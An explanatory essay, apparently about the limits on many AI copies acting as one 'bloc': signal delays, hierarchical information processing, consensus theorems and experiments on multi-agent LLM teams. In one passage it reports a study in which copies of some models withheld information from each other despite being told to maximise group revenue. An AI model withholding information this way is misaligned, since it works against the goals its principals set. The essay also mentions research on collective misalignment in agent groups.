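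| Link | One-way delay | Delay in the time of a mind 1,000 times faster than a human |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 km of fibre | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |

A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way message, so one exchange with Mars would last between four days and a month for the fast copy.

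### How far apart fast minds can work as one

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by emulations, which are copied human minds, and takes a thousand times human speed as typical. Two emulations at that speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals pass between them faster than they react, so he puts the maximum distance between them at 15 kilometres. Light takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel 15 kilometres and back, which the emulations experience as 0.1 seconds, a little less than a person's reaction time.

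Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few large cities, rather than the economy splitting into pieces 15 kilometres wide. The faster emulations and those doing closely connected work would be near the centre. He also expects managers to run fast so that each can direct more workers. A bloc could likewise speed up the copy at the top of a hierarchy, which would then read more reports in a day. But he estimates that the cost of running a mind rises in proportion to its speed, and a faster manager would also experience a longer wait for every answer.

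Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, considered how large a single mind can be by comparing the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system needs for one processing step. In a human brain the two are about equal, since a nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres, roughly as long as a neuron takes to fire. A human-like mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so at normal speed it could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. A mind a thousand times faster could spread over at most 30 kilometres.

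Sandberg thought that larger minds could still work if they had layers. In a person, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones correct them. The conscious mind still experiences itself as a single thing, although it learns of some of its own actions several hundred milliseconds late. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* reaches the same conclusion about planet-sized computers. A computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could keep its parts synchronized at 25 cycles a second, but a larger or faster one would have to be divided into regions that are each synchronized internally and communicate more slowly with the rest.

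Heat makes large systems even less unified. In one of the post's examples, slowing a computer to 3% of full speed cuts its heat output a thousandfold, which lets its radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The region that can stay synchronized grows only about 32 times wider, so the larger computer contains about 32,000 times as many separate regions.

Keith Henson, whose article Hanson discusses in *Henson On Ems*, applied similar reasoning to whole societies. He imagined minds running a million times faster than humans. If a question and its answer were to take no more than two seconds of their own time, they would have to live within 300 metres of each other, and he expected them to split into separate cultures of about 30 million. Hanson replied that the distance over which people can talk without delay has not mattered much for the size of cities or cultures. People shared a culture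 when news took weeks to arrive, and many cultures exist today even though almost anyone can phone anyone else. He also doubted that many minds could afford to run a million times faster.

*subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a LessWrong post, extends the argument to political power. To a mind running at a billion times human speed, a message across the internet would seem to take years. New ideas would arise locally much faster than they could spread, as happened when languages split into dialects. The post concludes that a single ruling agency, or even a world government, would be unlikely or impossible. One reader objected that an AI whose goals require communicating with the rest of the world can wait as long as it takes and doesn't always have to run at full speed.

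Patience can keep the members of a bloc on the same side, but it doesn't help them react to events. Another reader gave the example of electronic markets, which change too fast for trading machines to usefully consult similar machines more than a few kilometres away. A delay matters only relative to the speed of events. A delay of 0.1 seconds doesn't hurt a bloc that runs farms on every continent, however fast its copies think, because crops grow slowly. But if the bloc has rivals as fast as its own copies, they may be able to make many moves in that time.

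### Combining a million reports

Combining the information they receive often takes copies longer than sending it. Radner modeled this delay by treating managers as identical processors of limited capacity.

Suppose a million copies each report a number and the centre needs the total. One processor adding the numbers one at a time needs about a million steps. If many processors add them in pairs, they do half a million additions at once, then a quarter of a million, and so on. The total is ready after 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Doubling the number of reports would add one step.

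Adding in pairs takes a very large number of processors. If *P* processors each add up an equal share of the reports and then combine their totals in pairs, a million reports take about

1,000,000/*P* + log₂*P*

steps. A thousand processors need 1,010 steps, and a hundred thousand need 27. According to Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, Radner also charged a step for each message between processors, so using more of them shortens the delay but increases the total work. Radner found that the efficient networks are lopsided hierarchies, in which every manager handles the same amount of raw data and may have subordinates of several ranks.

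Twenty steps take almost no time if each is a simple addition. But if a copy needs a minute at each step to read two long reports and write a third, the summary is 20 minutes out of date when it reaches the centre.

A decision can use only a limited number of recent reports, a constraint that Van Zandt and Radner (1999) called the "iron law of delay" in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*. If a copy can combine at most ten reports at a time and needs an hour to do so, a decision made at noon can use at most ten reports that arrived after 10 a.m., a hundred that arrived after 9 a.m. and a thousand that arrived after 8 a.m. Adding copies doesn't raise these limits, because one copy still has to combine the results. Using more recent reports from one place therefore leaves room for fewer from another.

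Van Zandt worked out how much an organisation gains by dividing its decisions. In his example, it shares out a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. If a central office collects all the data and makes every allocation, it acts on data that are 4 + log₂*n* steps old, where *n* is the number of shops. Alternatively, the central office can allocate the resource to divisions, which then divide their shares among their own shops.

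With 1,024 shops, a single office acts on data 14 steps old. If the shops are split into 32 divisions, each division acts on data only 9 steps old, but the centre has to wait for the divisions' totals and acts on data 18 steps old. If 95% of any unusual need persists from one step to the next, 63% of it remains after 9 steps, 49% after 14 and 40% after 18. The split therefore improves choices between shops in the same division but worsens choices between divisions, and it takes about 4% more computation.

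The processors in this example share one memory, so they lose nothing when they communicate, much like the copies Patel imagines. The organisation still gains by leaving some decisions to its divisions, because calculation takes time. Van Zandt found no limit on an organisation's size when processing is free, but the top office's decisions are worth less as the organisation grows. If processing costs anything, as computing power does, there is a best size, which is smaller when conditions change faster.

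Large organisations can do better than small ones despite delay, because they benefit from averaging and can use news from one place in forecasts for another. If demand at a thousand shops follows the same weather, with random differences between shops, a firm can forecast the total from a few fresh reports and many older ones. Van Zandt and Radner found that larger firms do better in this case. But when demand at each shop is unrelated to demand at the others and losses rise with the square of the forecast error, the cost per shop eventually rises with the firm's size.

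In that case a firm can't solve the problem by having each division copy a small firm's procedure, because adding up the divisions' forecasts takes time. If it stopped adding them up, Van Zandt and Radner would count it as several firms, even if they all had the same owner. They model only one joint decision or no coordination at all, and leave out intermediate arrangements such as Van Zandt's divisions.

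Faster processing should raise the size at which delay becomes a problem. But Van Zandt and Radner noted a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms. They suggested that better technology also makes each firm's competitors change faster, so the same delay does more harm. Fast copies would have the same problem if their rivals also used fast copies.

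### Why adding workers stops helping

A group can also use extra members to finish one job sooner. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that the gain is limited if part of the job has to happen in sequence. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *N* workers and the rest can't, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If 2% of the work is sequential, a job that takes one copy 100 hours includes 2 hours that can't be shared, so the speed-up can't exceed 50 however many copies work on it. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that the limit is 20 when 95% of the work can be shared and 2 when 50% can. They also measured the speed-ups of small teams of copies.

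Amdahl's law doesn't count the effort of keeping workers consistent with each other. The computer scientist Neil Gunther added a term for it:

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1))

Here σ is the share of work that makes others wait, and κ is the work needed to keep each pair of workers up to date. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of *N*, so beyond some size, adding another worker makes the group slower. The group is fastest with √((1 − σ)/κ) workers. With σ at 0.02 and κ at 0.0001, this is 99 workers, who together are about 25 times as fast as one.

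| Copies | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Speed-up by Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 99 | 33 | 25 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 |

Ten thousand copies working this way are slightly slower than one copy. If better communication cut κ to a hundredth of its value, the best number of copies would rise tenfold, to about 990, and the speed-up would rise to 45. Sequential work would then be the main limit on speed, and faster messages could help very little.

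Neither formula limits the size of a bloc. The pairwise term assumes that every worker has to keep up with every other, but Mieczkowski and colleagues note that with a central coordinator the number of channels grows only in proportion to the size of the team. The coordinator can become a bottleneck, and if it assigns tasks in advance, a single slow worker can hold up the team. The formulas also describe one job of fixed size. If the sequential part stays the same while the rest of the work grows, a hundred copies can do about 98 times as much as one copy in the same time. A bloc can also put separate teams on unrelated jobs, as with Becker and Murphy's specialists.

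### What computer scientists have proved about agreement

So far every message has arrived, but if messages can be lost, agreement between loyal members can become impossible. In the two generals problem, two armies camp on opposite sides of an enemy, and they win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but he won't attack unless he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but he won't attack unless he knows the confirmation arrived, and so on.

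No exchange of messages solves this with certainty. Suppose some procedure did, and take one that uses the fewest messages. The enemy might capture the last messenger, so the general who sent him must act the same way whether or not the message arrives. The other general has to match the sender, so he must also act the same way whether or not he receives it. The generals could therefore leave out the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure used the fewest. Shared goals don't help, because the generals already want exactly the same thing.

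The two generals can still be nearly certain of attacking together. If the first sends ten messengers and attacks regardless, and each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through, the second fails to hear only once in 1,024 times. They can also agree on a time before they separate, as identical agents following a fixed rule do, but then they can't safely change it when one of them sees something new.

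In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published an impossibility result about computers that must all settle on one value, using a network that delivers every message eventually but may take any length of time. If even one computer might stop working, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will ever decide, because a stopped computer looks the same as a slow one. Suppose three copies of an agent must take the same road and the third hasn't answered. If the other two wait, they may wait forever. If they choose without it, it may only be slow and may have chosen a different road.

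Requiring a majority for every decision prevents conflicting choices, but messages can still arrive in an order that keeps interrupting the vote. In practice, engineers set time limits or let the computers choose at random, which makes a decision nearly certain. Paxos, a widely used procedure by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, never produces two conflicting decisions and finishes once the network behaves well for long enough. It needs a working majority, so a group of five can survive two failures.

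A group generally needs seven members to survive two failures if failed members may tell different colleagues different things, as traitors would. Shared goals rule out deliberate betrayal, but a language model can contradict itself by mistake, so a cautious group might still want seven members rather than five.

Links between places can also fail for hours. In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch proved Eric Brewer's conjecture that a system with broken links can't guarantee both consistency (everyone sees the latest change) and availability (every working part answers the requests it receives). Suppose two copies in different cities give out relief supplies from one stock, and the cable between them fails when a single generator is left. If a hospital asks one copy for the generator, that copy can either refuse until the cable is repaired or promise it and risk that the other copy has promised it too.

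The copies can ease this choice by dividing resources in advance. If ten generators are left, each of two copies can be allowed to give out five without asking the other. They will never promise the same generator twice, though one may turn away a hospital while the other has generators to spare. This works for anything that can be divided, but not for a single bridge or a decision about whether to go to war.

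### Agreeing about what is true

The impossibility results concern joint action over unreliable or slow links. Agreeing on an estimate can be much easier if the messages arrive. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that honest, rational agents who assign the same probabilities before they learn anything (a shared prior) can't knowingly keep different opinions, but he didn't say how long they would have to talk to reach agreement.

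In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson showed that the conversation can be short. If two such agents estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, they need to exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits to agree within ε with high probability. That is on the order of 100 bits to agree within 0.1 and 10,000 to agree within 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on how much either agent knows, so two copies that had each read a million pages wouldn't have to exchange those pages. The simplest method is for the agents to take turns announcing their current estimates, each updating on what the other has said. Aaronson extended the bound to three or more agents and gave a version of the method that agents with limited computing power can imitate.

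The result covers agreement, but two agents can agree without combining what they know. Suppose one copy knows which of two plugs a pump has, another knows which of two sockets the hospital has, and all combinations are equally likely. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the pump will fit. They tell each other 50% and agree at once, though one more message naming the plug or the socket would settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open questions when the agreed estimate is approximately correct and when agents can reach agreement through efficient computation. A plan also contains many quantities, and the copies may need a separate conversation about each.

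Copies of one model probably start with much the same prior because they have the same weights, but they may lose this shared prior if they then learn separately by changing those weights. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure for agents who first have to reach a common prior. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly as *N*²*D*, where *N* is the number of agents and *D* is the number of states the world might be in. Ten times as many agents would need about a hundred times as many rounds, although a better procedure might need fewer.

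Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a common prior to agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect rationality with a weaker condition on forecasts, roughly that they match what happens on average over many days. In the basic case, two agents agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of days after 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which is 1,000 rounds if ε and δ are both 0.1. That is a lot of rounds for one estimate, but like Aaronson's bound, the number doesn't grow with the complexity of the subject.

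### Which tasks need agreement

Many joint tasks need no agreement while they are under way. Van Zandt and Radner give the example of 1,024 firms that each choose the better of two projects. If each firm has one administrator, who can compare two projects in one period, all the firms can choose in one period. If the firms merge and want the best 1,024 of all 2,048 projects, comparing them in pairs takes more than ten periods. The merged firm may end up with better projects, since one firm may have had two good ones and another none, but it takes longer to choose them.

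Copies also don't need to agree on records that they can combine in any order. For example, warehouses that count the blankets they receive can add up their counts whenever the links work and still get the right total. Copies do need to agree on payments under a shared spending limit, because two payments that are each within the limit may exceed it together. They also need to agree when they edit the same file. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw copies silently overwrite each other's work when nobody had assigned the tasks.

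Copies need to agree when actions that are sensible separately would do harm together, and usually only a few copies take those actions. If two of 1,000 warehouses share a generator, the copies running the other 998 don't need to vote on its use. Distance limits how fast these small groups can decide if each decision depends on the one before. Two copies on opposite sides of the Earth take about 0.2 seconds to exchange a question and an answer, so they can make about five such decisions a second. Two copies 15 kilometres apart can make several thousand.

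A larger group can make decisions without its distant members. If most of the voting copies are on Earth, they can reach a majority without hearing from Mars. The copies on Mars learn of each decision 3 to 22 minutes later and have no say in it unless the others wait for them. They remain in the bloc, but they are not part of the single effective actor for decisions the majority makes within that delay.

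Some changes need everyone to act at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right early one morning in September 1967, and a driver who switched an hour before the others would have been in danger. The government set the date years ahead, so the news had plenty of time to reach everyone. A bloc can do the same with any change it can plan. But if a change responds to something one copy has just seen, the others can't safely join in until the news reaches them, which takes at least 0.1 seconds across the Earth and longer if messages may get lost.

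## Experiments that add more copies to one task

Researchers can measure coordination costs by giving the same task to one copy of an agent, then two, then more. Since 2025 they have run many experiments in which every agent runs the same model and only the number of agents or the way they exchange messages changes.

### Finishing sooner

Amdahl's law limits how much a group can speed up a job when part of it has to be done in sequence. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, models released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each job had 20 small programming tasks. In the most divisible jobs, 18 of them were independent of each other, while in the least divisible, 16 depended on one another.

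Under the law, five copies can finish the most divisible jobs at most 3.6 times as fast as one. Across all team sizes, the typical speed-up on these jobs was about 2.2, which is below the law's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone were not measurably below it. On the least divisible jobs, teams finished only 1.13 times as fast as one copy but used 5.8 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text (about three-quarters of a word each) that a model reads and writes.

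In those runs, the experimenters had assigned the tasks in advance. When the copies had to divide the work among themselves, the median speed-up over all jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team took longer than one copy working alone. Copies overwrote each other's files and started on functions before teammates had written the code those functions relied on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens but weren't faster.

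The copies presumably collided because, as with the unnumbered copies sharing a crane, nothing indicated which task each one should do. Assigning tasks in advance solves this and requires almost no messages, but it makes the team less flexible. With fixed assignments, the slowest copy in a round finished a median of 2.6 seconds after the average one, compared with 1.4 seconds when copies could pick up each other's unfinished work.

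### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

Speed is only part of what a team might gain, since several copies might also solve problems that one can't. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

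- separate copies that never communicate, whose outputs a final step joins together without comparing them
- copies under a coordinator, which divides the work and checks the results
- copies that debate directly with each other
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct messages

Every system had the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (roughly 3,600 words) per attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

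| Benchmark | One agent | Separate copies | Copies with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

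The records of the runs suggest why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. To assess a merger, one copy could follow the news and the regulators while a second read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent went through these sources one after another and examined none of them in depth. In Minecraft, a single agent built a diorite wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. The coordinator split this work among three copies. One researched the recipe, which takes a single look-up, another checked the inventory, which every copy could already see, and the third did the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages about a task that needed hardly any.

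Using a team lowered the score by an average of 0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, but the change varied enormously. The number of agents by itself had no statistically significant effect on the score.

An equal budget is the right comparison for a bloc deciding how to use a fixed amount of computing power, but it doesn't show what a team could do with more. In many earlier reports of successful teams, the teams used more computing power than the single agent, so teamwork alone may not explain their success. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, Stanford researchers found that the extra computing explains most of the apparent advantage of teams, with some important exceptions.

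### When one copy is already good enough

In Kim and colleagues' results, the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. In the equation they fitted to all 260 results, the part that depends mainly on the size of the team is roughly

(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × log(1 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The bracket reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to solving about 45% of the tasks. Below this score extra agents tend to help, and above it they tend to do harm.

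The threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it. Kim and colleagues checked the rule on two benchmarks, and it was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

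Under this rule, teams could still be useful as models improve. A stronger model crosses the 45% threshold on today's benchmarks because it solves more of the tasks. On a harder benchmark it would be below 45% again, and might gain from a team if the tasks can be divided.

Teams can also fail to help below the threshold. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 simulated conversations in which agents served the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each of six models worked both as a single agent and as a team of a coordinator, a database agent and a company policy adviser. The single agent and the team had the same budget for the text they wrote. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met the paper's standards and tied in the other. Over the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, the average gap was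 28 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44.

The tied comparison was near the 45% threshold. When Yang and Shi used the benchmark's usual simulated customer instead of their own fixed one, the team led that comparison by 10 points. The customer's behaviour can therefore determine whether a team seems to help, even with the same agents and budget.

### The best number of copies

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University looked for the best group size more directly in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds. Each copy read everything the others had said before adding its own comment, and at the end the first copy wrote the answer. They tested a small and a large version of two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

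With the small models, accuracy fell as copies were added. With the large ones, it typically rose up to a certain group size and then fell. The fall was steepest in subjects such as algebra and formal logic, where one wrong step ruins the answer. The copies' prompts gave them different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise, so they were less alike than copies with the same prompt would be. Removing these profiles changed the scores but not the general pattern.

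Larger groups produce longer discussions, and part of the problem might have been that models do worse with longer texts. Li and colleagues therefore added meaningless filler to make the text equally long for every group size. On abstract algebra, the larger Qwen model then scored 60.8% with two copies, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. They concluded that the copies were interfering with each other through repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning.

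The samples are too small to support such a precise conclusion. Each percentage describes 51 answers, from 17 questions per subject and three runs. Two copies got 31 right, four got 37 and eight got 33. Two questions changing from wrong to right in all three runs would account for the whole rise from two copies to four. Li and colleagues repeated the test in a group chat built with the AutoGen software, using the larger Llama model. Accuracy on algebra was 75% with four or five copies and 50% with six. If coordination got steadily harder as the group grew, accuracy would not normally drop so suddenly, so chance or some fault in the chat seems more likely.

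The growth in cost is on firmer ground because it follows from the procedure. Each of the *n* copies speaks three times and reads all earlier comments first, and the first copy reads everything once more before answering. The group therefore has to read

3*n*(3*n* + 1)/2

comments in total. That is 21 for two copies, 78 for four and 300 for eight. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the reading, and Li and colleagues did find that token use grew with the square of the group's size. On the harder reasoning problems, a single copy told to work step by step did as well as the best group or better, for a small fraction of the reading.

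Kim and colleagues also varied the number of copies from one to nine, using two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven copies. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams that debated peaked at a smaller size. A fixed token budget makes a peak almost inevitable, because larger teams take more turns and have fewer tokens for each. In teams of up to four, the number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. If that continued, ten agents would take about 157 turns, and a budget of 4,800 tokens would leave about 31 tokens, or 23 words, per turn. A single agent took about seven turns on average, with about 670 tokens for each.

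### An optimum of eight that depends on the measure

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, known for the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The agents ran the Kimi K2 model, took roles such as engineer, architect and project manager, and built eight web applications, including a shop and a library catalogue. For most of the applications, the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

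This doesn't mean that eight agents did the job best, or even most cheaply, because the total number of tokens kept rising with the size of the team. The part of the study that varied the team's size did not measure the quality of the applications. An average per agent falls at first whenever a project has some fixed cost to spread out. For instance, suppose a team of *n* agents uses

64 + 10*n* + *n*²

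thousand tokens, where 64 is the fixed cost of the project and *n*² is the cost of keeping everyone informed. The average per agent is lowest at eight agents, at 26,000. But eight agents use 208,000 tokens altogether, while one agent uses 75,000. The average shows where the total starts to grow faster than the team. Whether eight agents are worth having depends on how much better or sooner they finish.

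Wu and colleagues also designed a team in which a coordinator gives work to specialists who rarely talk to each other directly. On five applications, the team completed 84% of the required functions on average, against 51% for MetaGPT, an existing system that imitates a software company. The team also used about four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing. Its lead over Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent that used about as many tokens, was much smaller, at 85.7% to 82.0%, and the team took about a third longer.

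### Hundreds of copies

Groups can grow much larger if each copy reads less. Li and colleagues describe MacNet, a system that Chen Qian and colleagues presented in 2025. Its agents form a network in which messages flow in one direction and each agent receives only its neighbours' results. As the system grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, its performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off.

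The simplest network of this kind is a chain in which each copy improves what the previous one wrote and passes it on. A thousand copies in a chain read 999 messages in total, while a thousand copies holding a discussion by the Fudan procedure would read about 4.5 million. The number of copies that can usefully work on a task therefore depends on how much the procedure makes each of them read, much as the best group size for sharing a crane depended on the procedure.

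MacNet is a counterexample to the idea that groups of copies must get worse beyond eight or so. But its performance levels off, so the later copies add very little, and it doesn't show that a thousand copies are worth running. Kim and colleagues cite a survey that found no single pattern in how performance grows with the number of agents. A weakness of chains is that a copy near the end can't ask a copy near the beginning why it did something.

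### How errors spread

Copies that rely on each other's work can also pass on mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured this in two ways and got very different numbers. They first used the records of the runs to estimate the extra work that failures caused, compared with a single agent. The estimate was 17.2 times for separate copies, 7.8 for copies that debated, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for copies with a coordinator. They also compared how often the final result was wrong, and found a rate only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

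The smaller figures are a better guide to what a bloc would lose. Over all six benchmarks, a single agent failed on 53% of the tasks, separate copies on 63% and copies with a coordinator on 54%. The figure of 17.2 is also hard to interpret. It is meant to measure coordination failures between agents, but Kim and colleagues counted none among the separate copies, which never communicated. In their equation, this measure had a significant effect on the score only in combination with the single agent's score.

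The coordinator seems to have helped by checking the copies' work before combining it. One common error, leaving out facts that the agent had established earlier, occurred at a rate of 24.1% among separate copies and 8.3% among those with a coordinator. Separate copies could not catch each other's errors because the final step only joined their outputs. However, letting copies also write to each other directly made some errors more common. Misread messages and clashes over tasks occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator alone and 12.4% in the hybrid of the two.

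### Mistakes that copies share

Checking works only if the checker wouldn't make the same mistake. Suppose a copy gets 30% of a set of questions wrong, and five copies vote on each answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on about 16% of the questions. But copies probably share some of their mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh warned. Suppose every copy holds the same false belief on 20% of the questions, and on the rest each copy is wrong one time in eight, independently of the others. Each copy is still wrong 30% of the time, but now the majority of five is wrong on about 21% of the questions, and even the majority of a million copies would be wrong on 20%.

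Li and colleagues found something similar in the agents' transcripts. On philosophy questions, the larger Llama model did worse as the group grew, then partly recovered at eight copies. One question was about Aristotle's idea of incontinence, which means knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway. With four or five copies, the discussion filled with apologies and praise, and a minority confused the idea with a different one. With eight, enough copies repeated the answer their training favoured to drown out the confusion. That answer was right, but eight copies would probably have repeated a wrong one just as confidently. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents gave up a correct answer they had worked out themselves in order to agree with the group.

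A result in *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) suggests how much more a different agent can add than another copy. A system combining agents from several developers solved 40% of its tasks. Adding an agent that solved only 19% by itself, but was built to complement the others, raised this to 53%. If the new agent had solved 19% of the tasks the others failed on, the total would have been at most 51%. So either it was better at those tasks than at the rest, or the agents together solved some tasks that none could solve alone. Another copy of an existing agent would have failed on the same tasks and added nothing.

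However, mixing different models does not reliably improve a team. Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on the web-search benchmark. Teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. A weaker model can add more errors than it catches. Teams that debated gained 2 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to their stronger members. They also found that success was slightly lower when the agents' outputs overlapped more, but the correlation was only −0.14, which would explain about 2% of the variation.

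A bloc of identical agents can have its work checked by another copy, which makes the same mistakes, or by an outsider, which may not share its goals. Some checks avoid this problem. A software test can catch a faulty program even if every copy believes the program is correct, provided that whoever wrote the test did not share their mistake.

### Working together without practice

The copies in these experiments communicated in text, which takes a lot of compute to write and read. Kim and colleagues note that sharing internal representations directly could change how performance grows with the number of agents. The earlier cache experiments suggest that direct sharing would matter most when copies have different information. When copies discuss an exam question, they have all read the question already, so they have little new information to share.

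Developers have also mostly trained language models to work alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) examines whether this training produces agents that can collaborate flexibly, and notes that few benchmarks test long collaborations in which each agent sees only part of the situation. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Some failures look like conflicts of interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that copies of some models withheld information from each other although they were told to maximise the group's revenue. Li and colleagues report that Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that adding agents can make it harder for a group to reach a consensus.

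Teamwork training like TeamGym's could reduce these problems. A copy with this training would probably divide tasks better and send fewer compliments, but it would still have to read what the others wrote. The crane and Minecraft examples would also still apply, because practice cannot make three copies useful for a job that takes three steps in sequence.

The tasks were also small. An exam question takes up a tiny part of what a model can read at once, so one copy could consider the whole problem, and the other copies could add only another opinion or a faster result. A large software project or a country's power grid involves more facts than one copy can hold, so a single copy can't do the whole job and the group has to divide the facts among its members.

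## Experiments that divide information among copies

When each copy in a group holds a fact that the others lack and the group has to reach one decision, its situation resembles the one Hayek described. Psychologists have studied this situation in experiments on people since the 1980s, and found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows and miss the right decision when it depends on something only one member knows. Groups of language models have a similar problem. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) reports that groups whose members each held some of the facts reached 30.1% accuracy on the HiddenBench benchmark, averaged over 15 models. A single agent that held all the facts reached 80.7%.

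### Splitting the necessary facts

Park and colleagues built TeamGym to measure the loss from communicating facts separately from the loss from finding them. They tested 341 decisions based on 12 collections of material, including commercial contracts, company filings, medical records and computer code. For each decision they identified a minimal set of facts, called pivotal information, that is enough to determine the best choice. If even one of these facts is missing, the best choice is uncertain.

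To find the necessary passages, the researchers started with a decision whose right answer they knew and collected passages that seemed to support it. A model checked that the passages together led to the answer, then set aside one at a time and judged whether the answer was still certain. If it was, the researchers dropped that passage. Suppose a customer gives notice on 15 April to cancel a contract on 1 June, 47 days later. The contract requires 30 days' notice, but an amendment requires 60 days for large orders, and this order was large, so the notice is too short. The necessary facts are the amendment, the size of the order and the date of the notice. The 30-day clause is unnecessary because it doesn't apply to this order.

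Park and colleagues kept a decision only if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got it right at least once with all the facts, and if no member of the team could get it right alone. They then compared three conditions, using copies of the same model in each:

- One copy has all the necessary facts and decides.
- Each member of a team has one of the facts. A coordinating copy questions the members one at a time and decides.
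- Each member has documents that contain its fact, and must find the fact before it can pass it on.

Splitting the facts among the members lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, averaged over eight models. Having to find the facts in documents lowered it by another 19.9 points.

The 22.9-point loss comes almost entirely from dividing the information, since the facts, the model and the goal stayed the same. The loss would probably be smaller on decisions in general, because the check with GPT-5.5 removed many that an agent gets wrong even with every fact, and dividing the facts can't make those results worse. The 19.9-point loss is harder to interpret. A lone copy that had to search all the documents would also miss some facts, so only part of the loss comes from working as a group.

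Some of the loss came from messages that were too short. When Park and colleagues raised the limit on messages between GPT-5.5 team members from 32 to 128 tokens, success on two sets of legal documents rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

### Who speaks, and who knows what

Park and colleagues compared five ways of running the conversation. In three, the members speak in a fixed order, choose the next speaker themselves, or all write at once, and then a separate copy reads the transcript and decides. In the other two, a coordinator questions one member at a time or sends everyone the same question, and then decides.

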